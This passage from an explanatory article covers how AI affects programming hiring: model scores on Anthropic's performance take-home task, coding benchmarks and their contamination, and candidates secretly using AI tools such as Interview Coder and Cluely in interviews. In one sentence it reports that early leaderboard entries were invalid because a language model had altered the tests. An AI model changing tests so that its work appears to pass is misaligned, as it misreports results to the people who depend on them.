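For the next test, Hume moved away from familiar work and took inspiration from puzzle games by the studio Zachtronics, in which the player writes programs for tiny machines with odd restrictions. In one game, each chip holds only about ten instructions and can remember one or two numbers. Candidates solve several puzzles of this kind with as few instructions as possible. Hume deliberately left out debugging tools, so candidates have to decide whether to build some, perhaps with a coding agent. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and Hume's colleagues confirmed that people who didn't know the problem well could still beat the model.

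Hume says scores on the puzzles match the quality of candidates' past work, but these results are early and don't measure how people performed after Anthropic hired them. Hume regretted giving up the realism and depth of the original, and wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Realistic problems tend to resemble published ones, which makes them easier for a model. Losing realism is a serious drawback, because the case for work samples is that they resemble the job.

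### Newer models on the published task

Anthropic released the original task in January 2026 and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Opus 4.5's best result at launch, to send in their code and a résumé. The company said the fastest human solution, written with no time limit, was well ahead of anything Claude had managed, but didn't say by how much.

Other people then ran newer models on the task. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test* describes giving it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March 2026 with instructions of about five short sentences. GPT-5.4 reached 1,523 cycles in around two hours and 1,347 later in the same session. Claude Opus 4.6 then improved that solution to 1,280. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the rules page for a public leaderboard, lists 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 after a single four-hour attempt.

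| Who or what did the task | Working time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program, published version | none | 147,734 |
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, about equal to the best human in 2 hours | one casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours, with extra computing power | 1,579 |
| GPT-5.4 | about 2 hours | 1,523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours, with an improved set-up | 1,363 |
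| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |
| Best human solution | no limit | undisclosed |

Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs, so a repeat might give a different result. Even so, Fable 5's score is far better than the 1,218 cycles one person reported in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026). Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it also beats the company's best human score. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* said in February 2026, months before Fable 5's result, that a score below 1,000 was possible, so at least one person already knew how to achieve that.

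Automatic scoring also has to withstand cheating by the models. According to Mintlify, every entry below 1,300 cycles on the first day after the release was invalid because a language model had altered the tests. Paradigm now runs each entry on nine new sets of random inputs and counts the worst score.

There seems to be no public report on whether a newer model has beaten the puzzle version. Fable 5 needed about 27% fewer cycles on the old task than Opus 4.5's best result, so it would be surprising if no newer model could beat the puzzles. Anthropic's need for performance engineers has changed too. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article about an internal study at the company, reports that AI affected performance engineering especially strongly, and that one employee said the kind of people the team needed changed almost overnight.

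### What benchmarks show

A take-home task for one job at one company is a poor measure of programming in general. AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. For a long time, the most quoted coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The model gets the project's code and has to write a fix, which software then tests.

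OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the benchmark had become contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI also audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%.

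Scores kept rising anyway. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in R&D World's June 2026 comparison. If about 16% of the tasks have tests that reject some correct answers, a model that had never seen the fixes would probably struggle to score that high, so part of the score may come from memorized fixes. Employers who reuse old interview questions have the same problem with candidates who found the answers online.

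Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing code that a project would accept. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, review fixes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of them. METR doesn't treat this as a basic limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

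Cognition built FrontierCode to measure this higher standard. More than 20 experienced open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, using projects they maintain. They wrote a scorecard for each task, and a model that fails any essential item on it gets zero for that task. In version 2.0, the model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than in the previous version. These were some of the scores in October 2026.

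| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |

SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, so the company did not design the new version to make its product look good. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

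Some tasks are hard for AI even when they are fully specified. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) compares several models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Most scored around 90% on version 2.1, but none got above 58% on version 4. One version 4 task is to replace part of a well-known software library with code that runs at least 5,000 times faster. Few employers would set that as an interview question, so the low scores give people who write coding tests little reason to think AI would struggle with theirs.

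Agents can also beat specialists when the goal is clear. FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses the code from 48 published computer science papers. The researchers delete each paper's main contribution and give an agent five hours, without internet access, to write something better. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tests. The models may have seen some of the papers in training, but copying the published code from memory would not have been enough because they had to beat it.

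Agents now work for much longer than any interview lasts, and longer than a take-home task of a few hours or even a weekend. In Anthropic's own testing, Fable 5.2 spent 30 hours turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. It also helped engineers move large software systems to new technology, which the company says would otherwise have been impractical.

### How much code AI writes at work

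If engineers no longer write most of their own code, a test of writing code by hand measures a smaller part of the job. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share has probably risen a good deal since then, because coding agents have come into wide use. Such figures depend on how a company counts, since a single suggested line that an engineer accepts and a whole feature handed over to AI can both count as code written by AI.

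Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 agents under employees' direct control worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. It also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes to the code) as in December 2025.

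More code isn't necessarily more useful code. But according to the Korean summary, Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people. This is some evidence that the quality was similar, although engineers may give agents the easier work. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and they warn that adoption wasn't random. An engineer might have started using an agent because they were about to begin a large project.

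Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it makes the tools and its staff started using them early. Wilmers and colleagues think the company could show where others are heading, but a bank with 30-year-old software may follow much later.

### What people still do better

Cognition attributes the FrontierCode scores to models failing to infer what the user wants, ignoring unstated constraints, and not foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a neighbouring part has the same mistake, a thorough engineer would look for the second bug and fix both, but models often fix only the reported one. Good engineers also reuse the project's existing code, follow its conventions, and write tests that would catch a real mistake.

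The benchmark doesn't show that an ordinary engineer would do better than 45%, though. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project had accepted, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle cases that the solutions taken from the projects had missed. The benchmark's standard is therefore stricter than the one the projects had applied to their own contributors. METR's result has the advantage that maintainers judged the fixes much as they would a colleague's, but it covers older agents.

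According to Hume, performance engineers at Anthropic in January 2026 still did hard debugging, system design and performance analysis, checked that systems were correct, and made Claude's code simpler and more elegant. This is one manager's account, and models have improved a lot since then. But it fits with what Wilmers and colleagues found nine months later: hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise and writing code. The study also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. According to the Korean summary, agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person to reply, and the share of employees' work that went into managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

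Open-ended problems may still show who is good at this kind of work. Many people used coding agents in Parameter Golf, a machine learning contest run by OpenAI. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says the contest was useful for finding talented people. But the agents made it harder for the organisers to review entries, score them and work out whose idea was whose.

Judgment is much harder to test than writing code. Hume points out that the work engineers still do is difficult to assess objectively without a lot of time or shared knowledge of the system. An engineer usually learns a project's unstated rules over weeks, by reading its code and having colleagues reject changes. A candidate in a one-hour interview has never seen the project, and if the interviewer explains the rules first, the task becomes the kind of fully specified problem that models do well.

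## How do candidates use AI secretly in live interviews, and how often?

Several companies sell software that secretly gives a candidate a model's answers during a live interview, and some candidates use a phone instead. Most interviewers at large technology companies have suspected a candidate of secretly using AI at least once, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many candidates do it. Published figures range from 6% to 92%, mostly because they count different things.

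### Kinds of help

In the simplest method, a candidate types the question into a chatbot on another screen, or leaves a phone nearby with a chatbot listening, and reads out the reply. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring* drew on accounts from 49 people in the industry, about two years after ChatGPT came out. Kwinten Van de Broeck, an engineering director at the software company Cognite, described candidates in system design interviews who typed on a second monitor and read out the reply "in a robotic voice". Another interviewer described a candidate for a very senior job who used a word that didn't exist in a behavioural interview and couldn't explain it when asked.

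Hidden assistant software runs on the candidate's own computer, takes the question from the screen or the interviewer's voice, and shows a model's answer only to the candidate. *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) breaks down the cases found by Fabric, a company whose AI system interviews candidates while looking for signs of cheating. Dedicated assistants accounted for 45% of the cases, chatbots in voice mode for 34%, switching browser tabs or using a second screen for 18%, and live help from another person for only 3%. Fabric can count only the cases its software detects, so the true mix may be different.

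Some candidates pay someone else to take the interview for them. Karat, which conducts technical interviews for employers, lists this in *AI and the Future of Interviewing* as one of the two most common kinds of attempted cheating. A stand-in can succeed without AI if the employer never compares the person in the interview with the person who starts work.

In identity fraud, the applicant is not the person named on the résumé. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains staff in computer security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker who used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. The worker had passed four video interviews. Such a fraudster may be a good programmer, so a harder coding question would not keep them out.

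### Interview Coder and Cluely

The best-known hidden assistant is Interview Coder, built by Chungin "Roy" Lee, a second-year computer science student at Columbia University. It took screenshots of a coding problem and displayed an AI model's solution. NBC Connecticut's *Kicked out of Columbia, this student doesn't plan to stop trolling* reports that Lee said it took four days to build. Lee also said that using it had led to internship offers from all four companies where it was tried: Amazon, Capital One, Meta and TikTok.

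Lee recorded the whole Amazon interview and posted it on YouTube in February 2025. It got about 100,000 views before YouTube removed it over a copyright claim by Amazon. Lee turned down Amazon's offer and said that several of the other companies withdrew theirs after the publicity. Amazon would not discuss Lee, but a spokesperson said candidates must acknowledge that they won't use unauthorized tools in an interview or assessment. The other three companies did not respond to NBC.

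The claim of four offers therefore rests largely on Lee's word, and Lee admitted in 2026 to lying to a reporter about a later company's revenue. Lee had also practiced for about 600 hours and ranked in the top 2% of LeetCode users, so even if all four offers were real, they don't show that a weak programmer could have got them with the same software.

Two days after the video went up, someone claiming to work for Amazon wrote to Columbia and accused Lee of cheating, according to Gizmodo's *A Student Used AI to Beat Amazon's Brutal Technical Interview*. Gizmodo's *He Built a Tool to Get Around Big Tech's Recruiting Process* reports that Columbia put Lee on academic probation over the tool, then held a second hearing because Lee had posted the disciplinary file online, including a recording of the first hearing. The university suspended Lee until at least 20 May 2026 for posting the file. The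 documents Lee published support this, though many accounts say the suspension was for building the tool.

By then Interview Coder was earning $170,000 a month, Lee told NBC. At the price of $60 a month that Gizmodo reported, that would mean about 2,800 subscribers.

Lee left Columbia and founded Cluely in April 2025 with Neel Shanmugam, another former student, and Alex Chen. According to 404 Media's *The Man Who Wants AI to Help You Cheat on Everything*, Cluely did what Interview Coder did, but for any conversation, not just coding problems. Its slogan was "Cheat on Everything". Morris (2025) reported in *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool* that the company had raised $5.3 million within days of its launch. It raised another $15 million in June, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Journalists who tried the early version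 waited between 5 and 90 seconds for answers, a delay that would be hard to explain in an interview.

Cluely dropped its references to cheating in interviews and exams within weeks, and by November 2025 it was presenting itself as an ordinary note-taking assistant for meetings. Its prices still suggest another use. Toolradar's *Cluely* (2026), a price comparison from November 2026, lists a free plan, a full plan at $19.99 a month, and a plan at $149.99 that adds "undetectability". The extra $130 buys little except hiding the software from other people in the meeting. Some people may want that for innocent reasons, but a candidate would also need it to use Cluely secretly in an interview that forbids AI.

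Interview Coder is still on sale too. A press release from Interview Coder (2025) names Abdulla Ababakre as its founder and chief executive and does not mention Lee. The company sells a monthly plan and a one-time lifetime licence, the latter meant for people who expect to change jobs several times. It claims more than 97,000 users and says they received over 41,000 job offers in 2025. The job offer figure comes from the company's internal data, and there is no way to tell how many of those offers users would have received without the tool.

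### An experiment with ChatGPT

The best evidence on whether secret AI use works in a live interview comes from interviewing.io, a mock-interview company. Mroczka, in *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?*, describes an experiment in which the company told candidates to cheat and didn't tell the interviewers. In *How is AI changing interview processes?*, Lerner, who founded the company, dates the experiment to early 2024.

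The candidates were users of the site who were looking for a job, had at least four years' experience, knew ChatGPT fairly well and believed they could cheat without being caught. They were told to rely on ChatGPT and not to try to pass through their own ability. The interviewers thought the study was about how consistently they made decisions with standard and non-standard questions.

Each interviewer asked one of three kinds of question. Some took a question from LeetCode word for word. Others changed one slightly, for example by asking the candidate to sort a list of four different numbers instead of three. The rest wrote a custom question that did not match anything online. One custom question gave the candidate a chat log with a contribution score for each message and asked for the user with the median score, ignoring scores of 50% or less.

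The company ran 37 interviews and could use 32. In three of the other five, the candidate had solved the problem without ChatGPT. The remaining two used "custom" questions that turned out to be published ones with a new story. Mroczka gives a made-up example in which a girl has to find two numbered cards that add up to 18. This is the "Two Sum" problem, and ChatGPT easily recognized such questions.

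| Question | Usable interviews | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, word for word | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Published, slightly changed | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Custom | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Ordinary practice interviews on the site | – | – | 53% |

No interviewer reported suspecting cheating, although the survey afterwards gave them several chances to raise concerns. Of the interviewers, 72% were confident in their decision, and one thought the candidate was good enough to become an interviewer on the site. When a candidate did badly because they hadn't understood ChatGPT's answer, the interviewer put it down to lack of practice. Among the candidates, 81% had not worried about being caught.

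Candidates who cheated said that handling ChatGPT made the interview more difficult. One gave a perfect solution but struggled when asked how its running time would grow with longer inputs, a question ChatGPT had answered incorrectly.

The experiment shows that an unsuspecting interviewer can miss secret AI use completely. But the interviews were audio only, because interviewing.io keeps its users anonymous, so interviewers couldn't see a candidate reading from another window. No job was at stake, and more nervous candidates might have given themselves away. The company also chose people who thought they would be good at cheating. A real candidate, though, would combine their own ability with the model's, which the company asked participants not to do.

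The pass rates are less certain than they look. If the candidates with word-for-word questions had the site's usual 53% chance of passing, eight or more of the 11 would still pass about 16% of the time. Mroczka calls the improvement statistically significant, but a sample this small gives little support for that. The gap between published and custom questions is more convincing, since luck would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time.

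Mroczka concluded that companies should switch to custom questions immediately. There were good reasons for this advice in 2024, but the experiment's 25% result is hard to interpret because nobody answered the custom questions honestly, and the 53% baseline comes mostly from LeetCode-style questions. The custom questions may have been harder, in which case honest candidates would have done worse on them too.

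Models have also improved a lot since then. The chat-log problem is fully specified, so a current model should solve it easily, and Hume's experience at Anthropic suggests that a new question alone no longer gives much protection. In 2024 candidates also had to spend time typing a long, unfamiliar question into ChatGPT, but newer assistants read it from the screen. Custom questions do stop candidates who have memorized published answers, and in 2025 Lerner still described them as the way to make an interview cheat-proof. But the experiment doesn't seem to have been repeated with a recent model, and 25% is probably far too low for one.

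### How many candidates do it?

In Lerner's 2025 survey of interviewers about what had changed at their companies, 81% of those at large technology companies had suspected a candidate of using AI to cheat, and 31% had definitely caught one. These figures come from *The Pulse #146* (Orosz, 2025), which published the first results from 63 responses, 52 of them from large companies. Lerner's own article counts 67 responses.

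These percentages are shares of interviewers, not of candidates, and they count anyone it had ever happened to. If 8% of candidates cheated and interviewers always noticed, someone who had held 20 interviews would have an 81% chance of having met at least one cheat. Someone who had held 80 interviews would have about the same chance if only 2% cheated. The survey is therefore consistent with secret AI use being fairly rare or very common. It also drew on interviewing.io's own interviewers and users, who may pay more attention to cheating than most engineers do.

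This problem is worse in surveys of employers, because an employer sees far more candidates than a single interviewer does. The Institute of Student Employers, a British association with 290 member employers, surveys its members about misconduct in graduate recruitment. Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) reports that 92% had suspected or confirmed misconduct in 2026, up from 85% and 78% in the two previous years. It also reports that 66% had at least one graduate misuse AI in an interview, and 47% had candidates use it in online assessments.

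An employer that interviewed 1,000 graduates would have a 63% chance of at least one case even if only one candidate in 1,000 misused AI. ISE (2026) also reports record numbers of applications, which would raise the share of employers reporting cases even if candidates behaved no differently. The survey covers graduate jobs of all kinds, not just programming. More employers reported AI in interviews than in online assessments, even though cheating is easier in assessments. This is most likely because an interviewer can notice something strange, while a score from an unsupervised test looks the same however the candidate got it.

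Companies that sell tests and interviews come closer to counting the candidates who cheat, but they also profit when employers worry about cheating. Woven, which runs technical assessments, told The Pragmatic Engineer that it caught between 7% and 25% of candidates using AI in assessments that banned it. Its founder, Wes Winler, called this a low estimate and said the rates were higher among students and in international hiring. Those figures don't cover live interviews. Winler said most candidates who cheated in live coding did it badly, but Woven usually found out only after someone had failed the final round. Its staff then reviewed the recording of an earlier interview and saw the candidate looking off-screen and pausing a lot. Winler thought a fairly competent candidate would probably get away with it.

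Fabric's figures are much higher. Its software flagged 38.5% of 19,368 interviews held between July 2025 and January 2026. The share was 48% for technical jobs and 12% for sales jobs. Candidates with up to five years' experience were flagged at nearly twice the rate of senior ones. But Fabric counts a candidate as cheating when its software estimates the probability at above 40%, so the total includes people who, by that estimate, were more likely to be honest than not.

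Fabric says its software detects 85% of cheating but gives no false-alarm rate, so the true share of cheaters can't be calculated. It would be about 45% if the software never flagged an honest candidate, but only 10% if it wrongly flagged a third of honest candidates. Among people who took several interviews with Fabric, 30% were flagged every time. Vijayvergiya considers them habitual cheats. Some surely are, but software that mistakes a person's way of speaking or looking at the screen for cheating would also flag that person repeatedly. The salary data are in Indian rupees, so many of the candidates were probably in India, and all of them were interviewed by a machine. Rates may be different when a human engineer asks the questions.

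Karat reports that the rate at which it detected cheating rose five-fold over two years, though some of the rise may be due to its interviewers learning what to look for. Karat's *AI in Interviews* also includes the highest figure for any single test, from a technology manager who said that 80% of candidates had used a language model on an early coding test that forbade it. This is one manager's account of an unsupervised test, so it is weak evidence about live interviews.

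Surveys of candidates give the lowest numbers. In one published by the research firm Gartner in 2025, 6% of 3,000 job candidates admitted to interview fraud, defined as posing as somebody else or having somebody else pose as them. The question did not cover candidates who appeared under their own names and read out a chatbot's answers. People also tend to under-report conduct that could lose them a job, even in anonymous surveys, so 6% may be too low even for impersonation.

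Interviewers can miss cheating, and they can also suspect honest candidates. In the interviewing.io experiment, every candidate cheated and no interviewer suspected it, though interviewers have become much more alert since 2024. Alert interviewers will also suspect some honest people, because a candidate who pauses or looks away may simply be thinking. Kitson (2026), in *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*, reports that 89% of employers in the UK and Ireland believe they have made a similar mistake with written applications, turning away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, puts the figure for recruiters at 90%.

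The evidence supports only a rough answer. Secret AI use is common in unsupervised coding tests, where even the low estimates are about one candidate in ten. Many experienced interviewers have also encountered it in live interviews, and it has forced some employers to change their process. *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism* (Hatch, 2026) describes how it broke the coding rounds at Cisco ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring business, in 2025. The true rate in live interviews could be 5% or 30%, and it probably differs a lot between employers.

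### The candidates' defence

People who sell or use these tools usually justify them by arguing that the tests are flawed. Lee told NBC that LeetCode questions don't reflect real work and called them "riddles that you have to memorize." Isabel de Vries, head of marketing at the rival product Leetcode Wizard, said that such questions keep engineers from showing what they can do and don't account for the AI they use every day. Both were promoting products, but many programmers without that interest agree with them. De Vries's point about AI has grown stronger since 2025, as engineers at some companies now leave most of the coding to agents.

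Bernhardsson's argument that an unrealistic question can still predict job performance at least partly answers Lee's complaint. A director at a British digital agency told The Pragmatic Engineer that AI does much better on interview questions, which have to be self-contained, than on everyday tasks. A candidate who uses AI in the interview may therefore look much better than they would at work with the same AI. Agents have become far better at everyday work since then, which has narrowed the gap but not closed it.

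Vijayvergiya objects to the secrecy. An employer that forbids AI believes it is learning what candidates can do alone, and a candidate who reads out a model's answer misleads it. Candidates who think the rule is foolish can say so, or apply to one of the growing number of companies that allow AI. If a company has only one opening, an applicant who obeyed the rule may lose it to one who didn't. Stephen Isherwood, who runs the Institute of Student Employers, adds that candidates who cheat can hurt themselves by ending up in a job they can't do.

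The defence is more persuasive when an employer bans AI but doesn't enforce the ban. In Karat's story of the test on which 80% of candidates used a model, the company ignored the cheating and moved the top scorers to the next round. The ban therefore put the 20% who obeyed it at a disadvantage.

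## What does secret AI use do to the value of a test?

Secret AI use makes a test less informative when it helps weaker candidates more than stronger ones. If a few people do it, the employer wastes some interviews. If everyone does it and the model does all the work, the employer may as well choose candidates at random.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a programming job and 200 of them can do it well. The employer's online assessment passes 80% of those 200 and 20% of the other 800. That is 160 people from each group, so half of those who pass can do the job well.

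Now suppose that 30% of the less able candidates secretly use an AI model and that this raises their pass rate to 80%. The 30% is roughly in line with an industry survey mentioned in Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), which suggested that nearly a third of applicants use AI models on unsupervised tests. Of the 240 people who cheat, 192 pass. Another 112 pass from the 560 less able candidates who obey the rules, since their pass rate hasn't changed. In total, 464 candidates now pass, and 160 of them, or about 34%, are able.

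If 200 of 1,000 candidates are able, and all 1,000 use AI and pass 80% of the time, then 800 people pass and 160 of them are able. That is 20%, the same share as among the applicants, so the employer has learned nothing from the test.

The value of a test depends on the able candidates' pass rate divided by the others' pass rate. Before the test, the odds that a given applicant is able are 1 to 4, and a pass multiplies those odds by this ratio. Without cheating, the ratio is 80/20, or 4, which brings the odds to 1 to 1. When 30% of the less able cheat, their overall pass rate rises to 38%, the ratio drops to 2.1, and the odds after a pass are about 1 to 1.9. When both groups pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds. To meet one able candidate in the next round, the employer has to interview, on average, two people in the first case, about three in the second and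 five in the third.

### Why a higher pass mark doesn't help

An employer that finds too many candidates passing would normally raise the pass mark. Suppose it chooses a mark that only 30% of able candidates reach. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 1.4% of the less able would reach it without cheating. The higher mark works very well if nobody cheats, because 60 able people and 11 others pass. But if a model's answers score near the maximum, the people who use it still pass 80% of the time, and the higher mark mostly removes honest candidates.

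| Pass mark and AI use | Able candidates who pass | Others who pass | Able share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mark, nobody uses AI | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Normal mark, 30% of the less able use AI | 160 | 304 | 34% |
| Normal mark, everyone uses AI | 160 | 640 | 20% |
| Higher mark, nobody uses AI | 60 | 11 | 85% |
| Higher mark, 30% of the less able use AI | 60 | 200 | 23% |

Honest candidates lose even if the pass mark stays the same, because the number of interviews is limited. Suppose the employer can interview only 320 people. If it picks them at random from the 464 who passed, an honest able candidate's chance of an interview falls from 80% to 55%. If it picks the highest scorers first and AI users have the top 192 scores, the chance falls to about 51%. Less able candidates have a strong temptation to break the rule, because doing so raises their chance of passing from 20% to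 80%.

Spence's signalling example shows when a harder test could still work. In it, a unit of the signal costs weaker workers 1 and stronger workers ½, so any threshold between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups. If AI cut both costs tenfold, to 0.1 and 0.05, the employer could separate the groups again by asking for between 10 and 20 units. A signal can therefore still work after its cost falls, as long as it costs stronger workers less and the employer can ask for much more of it. If AI cuts the cost to 0.05 for everybody, both groups will produce up to 20 units, so no threshold separates them.

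The maximum score on a 70-minute assessment with four questions is four correct answers, and a model can produce those for a weak programmer about as easily as for a strong one. Anthropic had more room to make its take-home task harder, because the task had no obvious maximum score, but Claude caught up with each harder version within months.

### What happened to written applications

The best evidence of a hiring signal losing its value comes from programmers' application letters for freelance work. Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out near the middle of this period, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes an application with one click.

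They had a language model grade the letters on nine points, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task. Tailoring to the job counted double, and a letter that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They also measured how long each worker spent between opening the job post and applying, which clients couldn't see when they read the letter. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged about a minute and a half, and workers who spent longer wrote better-tailored letters, even when comparing letters by the same person. Those who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

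Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than average was worth the same as a price cut of about $26. In applications from March 2024 onwards, it was worth $14.85, a drop of 42%. Each extra point on the 18-point scale also went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star result before ChatGPT, but the figure was about zero afterwards. The later sample had only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

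The letters' scores varied more than before, so clients could still tell a well-tailored letter from a poor one. But the difference no longer helped them predict who would do the job well. Among letters written with the site's own tool, those that took longer to write scored lower. Clients also had more to read, because the average job attracted 63 applications instead of 29.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the loss of the signal from everything else AI changed, including the kind of work clients wanted to outsource. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the letters from it. In this simulation, mentioned earlier, clients hired fewer of the most able workers and more of the least able. Able workers who charged a lot lost the most, because they could no longer show that they were worth the price. Clients were about as well off as before,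 because they hired weaker people but paid about 5% less. An employer that pays a fixed salary would not get that discount. The simulation also assumes that letters become completely uninformative, while real clients still gave them some weight.

Other researchers have found that AI helps weaker writers most, which makes writing less useful as a signal. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the same site's writing tool raised workers' chances of hearing back from a client, and that people who had written poorly before improved the most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that weaker applicants gained most, but they didn't get more interviews, because the improvements were in standard parts of the letter that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

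Employers can use software to check whether code works, which they can't do with a letter. But the check helps them judge a candidate only if the candidate wrote the code, and they can't be sure of that in an unsupervised test.

### Evidence from unsupervised tests

Psychologists worried about unsupervised tests well before ChatGPT, because candidates could look up answers or get a friend to help. *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) pooled 49 studies with about 100,000 participants. People scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on average when unsupervised, enough to move an average person to about the 58th percentile. The gap was smaller for tests whose answers were hard to find on the internet, so the paper recommends unsupervised testing mainly for those.

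In two studies, unsupervised tests ranked people in much the same order as supervised ones. Chan and Ahn (2023) compared the results of nearly 2,000 students in 18 university courses that switched to online exams in spring 2020. The students' scores on the unsupervised exams closely resembled their scores on the earlier in-person ones. Norrøne and Nordmo (2025), in *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection*, studied 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces, who took an ability test at home and two supervised sets. The home test agreed with other measures of the same ability about as well as the supervised tests did.

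Cheating used to be hard to organise. *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf, 2024) points out that a candidate had to find someone who was clever, willing and free at the right time, and that an average friend wouldn't improve an average candidate's score. A language model removes the need for such a helper. The old advice to use questions that people can't look up no longer helps much either, because a model can solve new questions.

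Hickman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two commercial tests that employers use to select graduates. Candidates decide whether a statement about a passage is true, false or impossible to judge in the verbal test, and fill in the missing number in a series in the quantitative test. GPT-4 reached about the 95th percentile on the verbal test but only the 12th on the quantitative one. At that time, a candidate who relied on GPT-4 would have failed most quantitative tests, so an employer could have kept using those tests.

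This did not last long. Hickman then tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and found that it did well on pre-employment tests for entry-level professional jobs. Hickman told Virginia Tech that "few, if any, unproctored tests will remain safe" from this kind of cheating. Some gaps remained for a while. *How Well Do Multimodal Large Language Models Score on Visual Personnel Assessments*, a thesis that names ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3 as examples, found that models scored only at about the 50th percentile on a visual ability test. A high pass mark still works on a test like that because the models can't reach it. Newer models have since replaced those, and coding is one of the things current models do best.

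These studies show only what candidates could do with AI. The strongest evidence that the damage has been small so far comes from *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool), which used large archives of real applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test. Average scores barely changed after ChatGPT came out, and the small changes went in both directions.

This is hard to reconcile with the 30% scenario. To go from a 20% to an 80% chance of passing, a candidate must gain about 1.7 standard deviations. If 24% of all applicants gained that much, as in the example, the average score would rise by about 0.4 standard deviations, and Dabdoub and Pool would surely have noticed. So cheating on that scale probably didn't happen on those tests in the period they studied. But their tests did not involve programming, and applicants for programming jobs are probably quicker than most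 to use AI.

An average can also hide a small number of very successful cheats. Podium's *many cheat few succeed* (2026) reports on more than 106,000 test sessions in six countries. About one unsupervised candidate in five showed signs of trying to cheat, but only about one in 20 gained a meaningful advantage. Podium sells assessments and has its own method to promote, so its figures need some caution. They would help explain why average scores hardly moved, because if one candidate in 20 gained 1.7 standard deviations, the average would rise by less than 0.1 standard deviations.

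Even so few successful cheats can make a selective test much less useful. If 5% of the less able candidates in the example use AI successfully, the able share of those who pass falls from 50% to 47% at the normal mark, but from 85% to 59% at the higher mark. Employers with the most applicants are therefore affected most, because they often keep only the very best scores. Hickman and colleagues suggested that test developers check the distribution of scores for a second peak at the level a popular model reaches, since an average would not show it.

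### When an AI-assisted score still means something

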